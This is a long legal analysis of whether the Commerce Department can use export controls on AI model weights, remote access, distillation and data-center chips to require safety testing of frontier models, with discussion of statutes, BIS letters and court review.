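The case for requiring a license is strongest when a developer copies weights abroad, because an identifiable file crosses the border, which fits the ordinary meaning of export. The legal definition of export covers sending an item out of the country in any manner. It applies whether weights are software or technology, and it makes no exception for a developer that sends the file to itself. BIS already required a license for this kind of transfer in its January 2025 rule.

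Placing the weights with a foreign cloud company is an export for the same reason, but it raises more concerns for BIS because the company's administrators may be able to copy the file, and its government may be able to order them to. The company also becomes a recipient, so BIS's restrictions on particular foreign parties apply to it.

Cloud companies often copy files between data centers to spread the work or keep a backup. An automatic copy from Malaysia to Japan is a reexport even if nobody at the developer knows about it. If BIS required licenses for weights, the developer would need permission for every country where the cloud company might store them.

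Under section 734.18, sending or storing unclassified technology or software is not an export if it stays strongly encrypted between the sender and the intended recipient and the sender does not intentionally store it in Russia or a country under a U.S. arms embargo. A developer could therefore keep an encrypted backup of its weights in Malaysia without exporting them.

But the encrypted backup can't answer prompts. To run the model, the server in Malaysia has to decrypt the weights, which makes them usable there. A comparison on JD Supra of the State Department's rules for weapons with BIS's rules points to a possible gap. Under the State Department's rules, using a key to decrypt technical data abroad is itself a release. BIS's definition of release has no such clause and depends on a foreign person receiving or inspecting something.

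A developer could try to use this gap by sending the weights abroad encrypted, having its American engineers decrypt them on its own server in Malaysia, and arguing that it has neither exported them nor released them to a foreigner. The better reading is that section 734.18 exempts the weights only while they are encrypted, so a developer that keeps a usable copy abroad has exported them. Otherwise a company could avoid the controls on any software it sends abroad for its own use by encrypting it in transit. BIS could remove the doubt by adopting the State Department's wording.

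### What counts as a release

If no file leaves the country, the Commerce Department must rely on the concept of a release to treat access as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* defines a release as an inspection that "reveals" technology or source code to a foreign person, or a spoken or written exchange of technology or source code with a foreign person.

The word "reveals" requires the foreign person to learn something. According to the Harvard Law Review essay on the Anthropic order, BIS explained when it rewrote its definitions in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. "Potential access" is not a release, because it reveals nothing.

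Suppose an engineer in California on a work visa has a password to the storage system that holds the weights but never opens the file. On BIS's explanation, the developer has not released the weights to her. If she copies them to her own machine and runs experiments on them, the developer probably has released them. The definition of release fits this case awkwardly, because a person learns little by looking at a trillion numbers, and she can work with the weights through software without reading any of them.

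If an engineer needed an export license to access the weights, the developer would have to get it before it had a finished model to test, because engineers handle weights throughout training. BIS could require tests of intermediate versions, but the results might be weak evidence about the final one.

A user who only sends prompts to a model doesn't see its weights, architecture or source code. The essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to describe the model's answers as a release of its technology.

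The argument that remote access is an export is hardest to make for a foreign national inside the United States. The department can at least point to data crossing the border when the user is in Toronto, but for a Canadian in Boston it can rely only on the deemed export rule. That rule excludes object code. If weights are closer to object code, even giving her the entire file would not be a deemed export, and letting her query the model would be even less likely to count as one.

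### BIS's opinions on cloud computing

BIS has considered remote use in advisory opinions to companies. In January 2009 it concluded that renting out computing capacity is not subject to the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by WilmerHale). BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014.

The 2009 opinion fits AI models imperfectly, because customers who rent computing capacity run their own programs, while someone who prompts a closed model is using the provider's program. BIS's position on hosted software is a closer match. As the law firm Wiley describes it in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a company that put software on a U.S. server and let foreigners use it remotely did not export the software, as long as those users could not download it and received no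 code, license key or controlled technology.

Most use of closed models meets those conditions. Customers can't download the weights, and an account password doesn't unlock a copy of them. The condition about controlled technology is less certain to be met, because a model generates new text for each user, and some of that text could be technology that BIS controls.

According to Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 consistently treat remote access without a transfer of technology or source code as neither an export nor a deemed export. The firm reports that companies have relied widely on all three opinions, and that they were still on BIS's website after the Anthropic order. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (January 2026) also described this approach as BIS's current position.

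BIS can depart from the opinions, because they are answers to particular companies and not regulations. But a court would expect a reason for reversing a position that a whole industry had relied on for 17 years, and no public account of Lutnick's June 2026 letter to Anthropic mentions one.

It is unclear whether the letter covered remote use. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that Lutnick described the restricted act as "sending or taking" the model out of the country. He did not say whether answering prompts counted. Mayer Brown reads the letter as treating access as a release, and Anthropic acted as if it did.

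Lutnick's second letter, which exempted listed organizations that used Mythos 5, supports their reading. If remote use had never needed a license, most of those organizations would have gained nothing from the exemption.

### Distillation as a form of export

In distillation, a company trains its own model to imitate another model's answers. It might open many accounts, send the other model a huge number of questions, and train on the replies. The company never gets the original weights, but its model may gain much of the ability that made them worth protecting.

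The Harvard Law Review essay expects the Commerce Department to argue that access to a model is equivalent to release because foreign laboratories could use the model's answers to extract its abilities. Anthropic would have difficulty denying this risk, since it has often warned that laboratories such as DeepSeek have done this to its models. The argument also makes practical sense, because guarding the weights does less to keep a model's abilities from a Chinese laboratory if the laboratory can buy as many answers as it likes.

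The essay replies that distillation is only a possibility for any given user, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release. It also compares distillation to reverse engineering. BIS excludes object code from deemed exports, even though a programmer can, with enough work, reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a model a release.

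One weakness in the comparison is that BIS wrote an exclusion for object code into the regulation but has written none for a model's answers. The exclusion may mean that handing over object code would otherwise have counted as an export. But a person with object code can run the whole program, whereas someone sending prompts has much less. The exclusion also applies only to foreign nationals in the United States. Sending object code abroad is still an export, so the comparison is weaker for the user in Toronto than for the Canadian in Boston.

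BIS's January 2025 rule is further evidence against the theory. BIS clearly had distillation in mind when it wrote the provision on data from other models, but it did not restrict foreign access through applications. It treated distillation as a way to build a model that might need a license, rather than as an export of the original model.

A narrower version of the theory is easier to defend. Suppose a developer knows that one foreign customer has collected 50 million answers to train a competing model. The customer has already used its access, and the answers might count as technology because the customer needs them to develop its own software. The department would still need some basis for requiring a license, such as the customer's ties to a military-intelligence service. This version could justify restricting that customer, but not requiring a license for every foreigner who uses the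 model for routine tasks.

### Outputs as controlled technology

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's individual answer might itself be "technology" if it contains information necessary to develop an item that the EAR regulate. The department would then not need to show that using a model releases the model, because the developer clearly releases the answer to the user.

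The theory works well for some answers. An engineer who emails a Chinese company an unpublished method for making a controlled jet engine part has exported technology, and it would be strange if getting the same method from an American chatbot did not also involve an export. BIS's position on hosted software allows this result, because it protects a provider only if the foreign user receives no controlled technology.

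But the theory covers few answers, because most have nothing to do with a controlled item and many of the rest repeat published information, which is generally outside the EAR. For many list entries, the information must also meet the stricter "required" test, and a general explanation of how jet engines work would not.

The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the theory doesn't fit what Lutnick did. He restricted two named models rather than individual answers, which didn't exist yet when he imposed the restriction. A rule against future answers that might contain controlled technology again depends on potential access.

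Mayer Brown offers a reading of the letter that is closer to Rozenshtein's idea. BIS may have wanted to address what these models could produce for an attacker, without claiming authority over AI models in general. Under that reading, BIS would still have to say which outputs it controls.

Under the output theory, a developer could violate the EAR without knowing in advance what its model will output to a foreign user, so it would have good reason to test whether the model reveals controlled technology. This test would be much narrower than the evaluations discussed in the debate over frontier models. A model could pass it and still help a novice carry out a cyberattack with published techniques.

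### The November 2026 rule on data centers

BIS restricted one kind of remote access in section 744.24 without claiming that access is an export. Companies headquartered in China could not legally buy the most advanced American chips, but they appeared free to rent time on them in other countries. IAPS cites reports that China was renting the equivalent of 670,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would raise its total access to advanced computing power by about 60 percent.

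A supplier now needs a license if it knows that a foreign data center gives, or will give, companies from China, Macau and other countries under a U.S. arms embargo access to more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). BIS adds up all the chips these companies can access, and it includes companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

A chip's TPP depends on how many calculations it can do per second and how many bits each calculation uses. National Law Review (2026) puts an H100's TPP at 15,832, so 758 H100s exceed the limit, as do 334 of the newer B200s. A data center in Malaysia that rents 700 H100s to Chinese companies provides a total TPP of about 11.1 million, which is below the limit. If it shares workloads with a linked center that rents them another 100, BIS counts the two together, and the total of about 12.7 million exceeds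 the limit.

The license requirement applies to chips because BIS has clear authority over them. They are on the control list, and they either leave the United States as physical goods or come under the EAR because their makers used American technology. BIS can regulate chips even after delivery without claiming authority over services, because it treats a later change to a restricted use as an in-country transfer. The data center then needs permission even if it had no part in importing the chips (National Law Review, 2026).

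In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls," since companies headquartered in these countries already needed a license to receive the chips. WilmerHale thinks BIS appears to be claiming authority over a service that foreign companies provide, and doubts whether the statute supports every part of the rule. Wiley thinks BIS has narrowed its old view of cloud computing without abandoning it.

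The rule's treatment of American data centers supports the view that BIS still restricts remote access to chips only when the chips themselves have been exported. A Chinese company can rent the same chips in Virginia without triggering section 744.24, because those chips have never left the country. If BIS considered remote access itself an export, it could have covered the chips in Virginia too. This is not conclusive, since the government may have wanted to keep business for American data centers.

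BIS also claims that part of the restriction is old, because another provision, section 744.23, already required a license to export chips to a data center if a Chinese company was its main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. The first National Law Review article criticizes this as a retroactive reading, because BIS had never clearly said that a 2023 ban on exporting chips "for" a Chinese company included renting them to it. BIS is evidently willing to read its powers broadly, but here too the license requirement applies to the export of a chip.

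Section 744.24 applies regardless of what a model can do. The same 758 H100s count whether a Chinese company uses them to train a frontier model or to predict the weather. BIS exempts only systems that do nothing except recommend or sort products and content, and the exemption excludes any system that generates new content.

The rule may still affect American developers that host models abroad. BIS covers indirect access, and WilmerHale notes that this can include a data center's customer that provides AI models to a Chinese company. Suppose the California developer rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia and uses all of them to answer prompts from companies headquartered in Shanghai. That is about 15.8 million units, so the data center may need a license. The units are harder to count if the Shanghai companies share the chips with thousands of other customers. In either case, BIS would be licensing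 the use of the chips, and the developer's weights would not need a separate license.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle the question by giving BIS direct power over remote access. On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, brought it up under a fast procedure for bills with wide support (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026). It had not become law when WilmerHale wrote about the data center rule on November 18, 2026, and it will lapse unless this Congress enacts it before ending in early January 2027.

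The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would add remote access as a new category alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The category covers a foreign person's use of an item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The Senate's bill, S. 3519, is much narrower, and IAPS compares the two.

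| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under U.S. export jurisdiction | Items on the control list |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people under the jurisdiction of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, including Hong Kong and Macau |
| Services | Any network connection, apparently including finished software | Rental of basic computing infrastructure |
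| Prompts to a closed model | Probably covered, if the Secretary finds a serious risk | Not covered |

The House bill would cover both contested cases. A Canadian in Boston who sends prompts to a server in Virginia is a foreign person using an item from another location, so the department would no longer need to call this a release. The required finding of serious risk would also give the Secretary a reason to have a model tested first. The Senate bill would do neither, because weights are not on the control list and a customer who sends prompts is not renting basic infrastructure. IAPS wants the Senate to add platforms on which customers train or run models, and says that if Congress extends the power to finished software, it should set careful limits.

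Critics of BIS's recent actions see the bill as a sign that BIS needed more authority. WilmerHale says BIS lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the statute. If so, BIS did not think it already had the power that the department seems to have used in June. Mayer Brown argues more broadly that the bill reflects legislators' judgment that BIS needs additional authority to control remote access.

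Mayer Brown's argument is weaker, because the House may vote to clarify a power that an agency already has, and one chamber's vote doesn't settle what Congress meant in 2018. Supporters were also thinking mainly about chips. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House committee on competition with China praised the bill as a way to restrict access to "technologies, including AI chips." BIS's lobbying is better evidence because it matches what BIS had told companies since 2009. But an agency may ask for a clear statute to avoid lawsuits over a power it believes it has, so a judge would probably treat the lobbying as support for an argument from ECRA's text, not a substitute for one.

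### Which deployments a testing condition could reach

If BIS again required a license for closed weights, it could attach a testing condition to every usable copy that a developer places abroad, whether on the developer's own servers or a cloud company's. The condition could also cover later transfers from one foreign country to another. It might apply to foreign engineers who work with the weights in the United States, if weights count as technology under the export rules. It would not cover encrypted backups, which do little harm while nobody can decrypt them.

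The much larger gap is that, under BIS's traditional view, a developer exports nothing when its model stays on American servers and answers prompts from around the world. A developer that wanted to avoid testing could therefore close its foreign servers and serve everyone from the United States. Responses would take longer to reach foreign users, American data centers have limited capacity, and some foreign customers insist that their data stay in their own country. Many developers might still prefer these drawbacks to a long delay.

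A testing requirement for foreign hosting could still produce information about models that run in the United States. To host a model on even one server in Malaysia, a developer would have to test the weights, and the results on the model's underlying abilities would also apply to an identical copy in Virginia. The two copies may have different safeguards, so testers would have to check those separately.

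The government would have less power to act on what it learned. If the model did badly in testing, BIS could refuse the license for the Malaysian server, but the developer could keep serving the same Malaysian customers from Virginia.

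## Which legal instrument could carry a testing requirement

The Commerce Department could use five instruments under existing law to require a license for closed weights and make testing a condition of the license. Congress could create a sixth instrument.

| Instrument | Legal basis | Speed | Public? | Reach | Chance to comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New list entry | ECRA's power to keep a control list | Usually months | Yes | Every exporter of the weights described | At BIS's choice, often after the rule takes effect |
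| Temporary 0Y521 entry | The same power | Faster, once Defense and State agree | Yes | The same, for up to three years | At BIS's choice |
| Interim control on emerging technology | Section 4817 of ECRA | Fast, but only after a slow identification process | Partly | Technology the government has identified | Required during identification |
| New end-use control | ECRA's power to restrict threatening end uses | Usually months | Yes | Stated uses or users of any item | At BIS's choice |
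| Is-informed letter | A clause in an existing end-use control | Hours | Usually not | One company's named transactions | None |
| New statute | Congress | Often years | Yes | Whatever Congress decides | Hearings and lobbying |

### Rules for every exporter

A new list entry is the most natural choice for requiring testing, because an entry describes the item itself. BIS could define the entry by a model's scale, as it did in ECCN 4E091, or by the model's abilities. Every developer whose weights fit the description would need a license on the same terms.

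BIS would not have to seek public comment before issuing a testing requirement, because 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts actions under ECRA from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), including the duty to publish a proposed rule and consider comments on it. The section does require the President to give two congressional committees advance notice of proposed changes to the EAR and explain the reasons.

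The exemption was already in the previous export statute. The corresponding section of that statute, *Administrative procedure and judicial review* in the U.S. Code, also stated Congress's intent that new controls be proposed first, where practicable, so that the public could comment. In 1991 the Administrative Conference, a federal body that studies how agencies work, concluded that the exemption was unnecessary and urged Congress to repeal it. Congress instead carried it over into ECRA in 2018 and left the statement of intent out of section 4821.

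BIS sometimes asks for comments anyway. It published *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) as a proposal. But its January 2026 rule on chips for China took effect without a comment period, according to National Law Review. It is taking comments on the November 2026 data center rule only now that the rule is in force. If BIS took comments on a testing rule early, outside researchers could point out that a test is easy to cheat on before developers had to rely on it.

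If BIS could not wait for a permanent entry, it could use the 0Y521 series, a temporary part of the control list. *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2012) set up the series for items that deserve control but fit no existing entry. The "Y" stands for the product group, so software goes under 0D521 and technology under 0E521. BIS could write an entry in each group and decide later whether weights are software or technology.

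Commerce needs the Defense and State departments to agree that the item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify control (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2022). The entry lasts a year and can be extended twice, for a year each time, according to the lawyers McBride and Palmeri. During that time the government is supposed to seek a matching control from other countries, write a longer-term control itself, or decide that the item needs none. A developer cannot appeal the classification through BIS.

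BIS has already used the series for a kind of AI, when in January 2020 it put software for training neural networks to recognize objects in satellite images under 0D521 and required a license to export it anywhere except Canada. Mayer Brown suggests on Mondaq that BIS could do the same for frontier models once it has decided which technical parameters concern it, so that all developers would know the threshold. This would be faster than a permanent entry and fairer than a letter. But BIS would have to test some models to choose the parameters, so the first evaluations would depend on voluntary cooperation.

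An end-use control can cover weights that aren't on the control list, but it is poorly suited to requiring tests. The developer would have to ask who was going to run the model and why, while an evaluation is meant to find out what the model can do. BIS could require a license for weights going to any foreign data center that offers a model to the public, and then demand test results. But BIS would have to explain why that use threatens the United States even when the model is harmless.

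A related power might cover some remote use. In January 2021 BIS issued *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security), which restricts specific activities by Americans that support military-intelligence services, even when the items involved are not subject to the EAR. A developer that knowingly answered prompts for Russian military intelligence might therefore need a license even if the answers were not exports. The power covers only a short list of purposes, such as military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction, so BIS could not use it to require testing of models offered to ordinary customers.

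### How is-informed letters work

Several of BIS's end-use controls include a clause that lets it tell a company by letter that particular transactions carry an unacceptable risk of the use in question. BIS has no general power to regulate companies this way. Without a letter, a company needs a license only if it knows of the forbidden use. Once it receives a letter, it needs a license for every transaction the letter names, whatever it knows about the customer. Its competitors have no new duty unless they receive letters too.

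Secrecy is BIS's choice. Under the clause in section 744.22, for example, it can give the same notice in the Federal Register.

Just Security notes that public restrictions often follow BIS's letters to chip companies. In August 2022 BIS told Nvidia and AMD by letter that they needed licenses to sell their best AI chips to China, and in October it published a rule applying similar limits to everyone.

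Nvidia designed its H20 chip for sale in China within the published limits. On April 9, 2025, BIS told the company by letter that it needed a license to export the chip there and that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future." According to National Law Review, the only public record is a filing in which Nvidia told investors about the letter and a $5.5 billion charge. The government reversed its position in July and sales resumed, again without a public document.

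BIS can withdraw a letter as easily as it sends one, which gives the company a strong reason to negotiate in private. In the two best-known cases, the H20 and Anthropic's models, BIS gave way without a court order, and the Anthropic restriction lasted only 18 days. These cases don't support National Law Review's conclusion that such restrictions, which take effect instantly, take a lawsuit to remove.

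BIS could use a letter to make one developer test one model. The letter could tell the developer which tests to run, and BIS could grant a license after seeing the results. Few companies build frontier models, so BIS could write to all of them. But nobody outside BIS could check that it was asking the same of each company, and a new developer would not learn the standard until it received its own letter. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made a similar complaint at the July 2026 hearing. According to S&P Global, he said the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

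Congress would also have less chance to intervene. GAO applied the Congressional Review Act to BIS's announcement that it would not enforce the January 2025 rule, but the Act exempts rules addressed to particular parties, and a letter to one company probably qualifies for that exemption.

### Did section 4817 support the June 2026 letter?

One of the two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, on emerging and foundational technologies.

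Section 4817 sets up a two-step procedure. In the first step, several agencies together identify technologies that are essential to national security. They must consider how far other countries have developed each technology, how export controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether the controls would keep it from spreading. They must also allow a period for notice and comment. The exemption in section 4821 doesn't remove that duty, because the duty comes from ECRA, not the APA.

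In the second step, according to the text published by FindLaw, the Commerce Secretary controls "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)." The Secretary may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export."

The words about informing a person support the government's position. Congress expected the department to send letters to individual companies, so a control on one company's product is acceptable in principle. But the earlier phrase requires the product to contain technology that the agencies have already identified, and no public record shows that they had identified Anthropic's models or any class of models that included them.

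The nearest thing is a November 2018 notice in which the Commerce Department asked for comments on how to identify emerging technologies in 14 categories, including artificial intelligence (Ambrose 2018). The notice did not itself identify any such technologies, and the AI category was broad enough to include spam filters.

The government could reply that an interim control would be useless if it had to wait for a long public process, since the technology might have spread by then. That worry is fair, but "interim" can more simply refer to the gap, often months long, between identifying a technology and publishing detailed regulations on it. A letter is still useful in that gap, and this reading gives effect to every word of the section.

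Other parts of section 4817 cause trouble too:

- **Countries and users.** In choosing how strict a control should be, the Secretary must take into account which countries are already restricted and who is likely to use the technology. Lutnick's requirement was the same for Canada as for North Korea.
- **Informational materials.** The Secretary may not use the section to control technology described in section 1702(b), part of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which protects informational materials. The Harvard Law Review essay treats this protection as a limit that IEEPA has and the EAR lack. That is true of most of the EAR, but not of controls under section 4817. Courts have not decided whether weights or a model's answers are informational materials.
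- **Technology already on the list.** The section excludes several kinds of "critical technologies," which include items on the control list for reasons of regional stability. ECCN 4E091 was an entry of that kind and was still in the regulations in June 2026. If Anthropic's weights met its test, they arguably fell outside section 4817. Anthropic has not published the number of training operations, so nobody outside can settle the point, and the entry's removal in November ends the problem for future controls.

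The wording of section 4817 did not allow Lutnick to skip the identification process. The section could still support a testing requirement if the agencies first publicly identified a class of frontier models. That process would be slow the first time, but afterwards the Secretary could send the developer of each new model in that class a letter saying that the model needed a license and an evaluation.

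### Could section 744.22 cover every foreigner?

Lutnick's other ground covers any item subject to the EAR, so nobody had to identify a technology first. *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* (Bureau of Industry and Security) sets out this ground, which applies to the military-intelligence services of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few countries under wider embargoes, such as Iran and North Korea. BIS may require a license for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that one of these services will get the item, or that someone will divert it to a military-intelligence use in one of these countries.

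These services are the intelligence and reconnaissance branches of armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. BIS covers other government intelligence agencies in a separate section.

To justify requiring a license even for a nurse in Norway, the government would argue that access could be diverted to foreign military intelligence. A GRU officer might use a front company in Singapore or a stolen identity in Oslo, so any foreign account could be his. Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, finds no precedent for the letter's reach but accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

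The diversion argument justifies too much. The same officer could use a front company in Delaware, yet the letter left Americans free to use the models. BIS could also apply the argument to any popular product that a spy might want, including laptops, in which case the list of countries and the word "specific" would limit nothing. The argument is weakest for Anthropic's own staff. To restrict a Canadian engineer in California, BIS should have some reason to think she would pass the model to one of these services. Two weeks later Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, the less protected model, which suggests that he had no such reason.

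The license procedure in section 744.22 also shows that BIS wrote the section for narrower cases. An applicant must report everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user, and an applicant seeking a license for the Norwegian nurse would have nothing to report. BIS reviews all these applications under a presumption of denial, which makes sense for a shipment to the GRU but would undermine a testing scheme in which a good result is supposed to lead to a license.

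BIS would have a much stronger legal basis for using section 744.22 against customers in China and Russia, or against intermediaries it had reason to suspect. But a letter covering only those parties could not make a developer test a model before hosting it in Britain or Japan.

### Is safety testing a purpose of export control?

A well-drafted list entry would avoid these problems, but it would face an objection about its purpose. Congress gave Commerce the power to control exports for national security and foreign policy, not to regulate the safety of products that Americans use at home. If BIS required a full safety review before a developer could copy its weights to Malaysia, a judge might suspect the real target was the model's release in the United States.

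ECRA's statement of policy, as codified in the U.S. Code, gives the objection some support. Congress wanted national security controls tailored to "core technologies and other items" that could pose a serious threat to the country. It also declared that national security depends on American leadership in science and technology, and a slow testing program could harm that leadership.

One argument for a testing requirement is that BIS can't judge what an export would do without knowing what the item can do. BIS can look up a chip's processing speed, but someone has to test a model to find out whether its weights would help a hostile government shut down a power grid. ECRA lists weapons of mass destruction and the disruption of critical infrastructure among the dangers it addresses, and tests for biological, chemical and cyber misuse measure how much a model adds to those dangers.

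This reply is convincing for tests whose results could change the decision on the license. These clearly include tests of a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, but not tests of whether it gives American teenagers bad medical advice. Tests for deception or resistance to human control are harder to classify. They matter to national security if a model running abroad could cause serious damage on its own, but BIS would have to explain the connection.

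The reply also limits what BIS could forbid while it waited for test results. BIS could keep the weights from leaving the country, but it would have no obvious basis for stopping the developer from selling access in the United States. A challenger would look closely at officials' stated aims, and Kessler's warning to companies that don't follow the voluntary path would be useful evidence that the department wanted control over domestic releases.

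### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not rely on a little-used part of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal.

The most relevant ruling of 2026 is *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on February 20. The administration had imposed tariffs under IEEPA, relying on the president's emergency power to "regulate" the "importation" of goods. The Court held, six to three, that these words do not authorize tariffs. Three justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, and the other three thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the doctrine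 should not apply in foreign affairs.

A developer could use this ruling to argue that the government can't cite foreign threats to read a vast new power into general wording. ECRA does not mention AI models, and a license requirement could delay products that millions of people use. BIS's advisory opinions on remote use and its lobbying for the Remote Access Security Act would also help the developer.

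The government would argue that IEEPA does not mention tariffs, whereas ECRA is about licensing exports. That argument is strong for weights that leave the country, because BIS has added new technologies to the control list for decades and frontier weights would be one more. The argument is much weaker if the department treats every model response to a foreign user as an export, or uses a license for a copy in Malaysia to control a domestic release. The doctrine is therefore a reason to base a testing requirement on the transfer of weights.

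IEEPA would be a poor substitute for ECRA. The Treasury Department has used it to restrict some cloud-based services to Russia, so it may cover services that the EAR do not. But the Harvard Law Review essay points out that IEEPA's protection for informational materials applies, that the existing emergency order on information technology deals with imports, and that Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. *Learning Resources* also gives judges a new reason to read IEEPA narrowly.

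### What courts can review

A company challenging BIS has fewer claims available than one challenging most other agencies. The APA normally lets a court set aside an agency's action if it is arbitrary or if the agency skipped a required procedure, but Section 4821 removes these grounds for actions under ECRA. A court might have set aside another agency's order over an unexplained change of position like BIS's on remote access, but a company challenging BIS could use that change only as evidence of what ECRA means.

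A company can still bring two kinds of claim. It can argue that the government violated the Constitution, for instance by punishing the company for its opinions, or that the department exceeded the powers Congress gave it, which lawyers call an *ultra vires* claim. A federal appeals court recognized both in *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a case under the earlier export statute, which had the same exemption.

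*Ultra vires* claims rarely succeed. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited them to cases where an agency acts entirely beyond its powers and violates a specific prohibition in a statute.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had already applied a similar standard to ECRA in 2022. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, argued that the act did not allow Commerce to put it on the Entity List over forced labor. The court refused to suspend the listing because it saw no clear enough violation of the statute. A judge who followed that decision would probably not strike down a control list entry for weights just because its testing condition also improved safety at home.

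The June 2026 letter was more exposed to an *ultra vires* claim because Section 4817 limits controls to technology that the agencies have identified and expressly prohibits controls on informational materials. The argument from section 744.22 is less suited to such a claim because its limits are in BIS's own regulation, although courts generally expect agencies to follow their regulations.

It is uncertain how much weight a judge would give to BIS's reading of ECRA. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on the meaning of unclear statutes. But the Court based that ruling on section 706 of the APA, and ECRA exempts the department from that section.

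The developer is the most obvious plaintiff, but it may prefer not to sue, because it will need licenses and goodwill for later models. While Anthropic's customer Legion LegalTech was suing over the June order, Anthropic said it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership," according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*.

Customers can sue if they can show that the order injured them. Legion said that its software team in Canada had lost access and that it was falling behind competitors and could never catch up. The government could have blamed Anthropic's decision to shut off everyone, but the order itself excluded the Canadian staff. A Malaysian company would have a harder time suing, because foreign companies operating abroad generally cannot claim rights under the U.S. Constitution.

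A developer could also disobey the order and contest it when BIS tried to impose a penalty. ECRA's exemption from the APA doesn't cover penalty cases, so the accused company would get a formal hearing. Few companies would risk criminal charges and a ban on all their exports for that hearing.

Judges often defer to the government on whether something threatens national security, but courts have reached different results in recent cases about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. In August 2026 a California federal court held that one designation of the company as a supply-chain risk was invalid and unconstitutional retaliation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different statute, and found "ample support" for the security judgment, according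 to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case.

A developer would therefore do better to argue about the limits of the statute, or about officials' motives, than about how dangerous its model is. BIS could weaken both arguments by publishing a standard and applying it to everyone. It could then show a judge that it had refused a license because of a test result that would have counted against any other company.

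### Bills that would settle the question

In May 2024 Representative Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and members of both parties introduced the ENFORCE Act, H.R. 8315. It would have amended ECRA to give Commerce explicit power to control exports of "covered artificial intelligence systems" and related activities by Americans. The committee approved the bill, but that Congress ended without passing it.

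Unlike ECCN 4E091, the bill initially defined covered systems by their abilities. The definition included systems that could make it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, even if the developer had added safeguards. A developer would have had to test its model to know whether it was covered. But the bill did not itself require an evaluation or choose the tests, so BIS would still have had to do both by rule or in individual licenses.

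The ENFORCE Act would have answered the objection that Congress never gave Commerce power over AI models. The House's Remote Access Security Act would let BIS license foreign use of a model on an American server. Congress would need to combine the two ideas to give BIS clear power over both weights and access. It would also need to mention evaluations to remove doubts about testing as a purpose of the controls.

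Congress could also require testing directly. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to take part in an Energy Department testing program before deploying them. Such a law would apply even to models that never leave the United States, so it would not matter whether responding to a prompt from abroad counts as an export.

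On the day of the June order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts," S&P Global reported. Kessler told the House in July that he expected the government to write more rules on the release of frontier models, but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security."

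## How a license could require evaluations

Even if BIS or Congress restored a license requirement for closed weights that a court would uphold, BIS would still have to turn testing into a duty it could enforce against a particular developer. It could ask for test results with the license application, make testing a condition of the license, or create a license exception for developers that test their models.

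| Place of the test | When BIS sees the result | What BIS can enforce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| License application | Before it decides | Complete and truthful reporting | The developer may stop testing once it has the license |
| License condition | Before or after the export, as the license provides | Retests, safeguards and reports | BIS cannot recall a copy that has left |
| License exception | Only if the exception requires a report | One published standard for every developer | The developer decides for itself whether it qualifies |

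### Asking for results with the application

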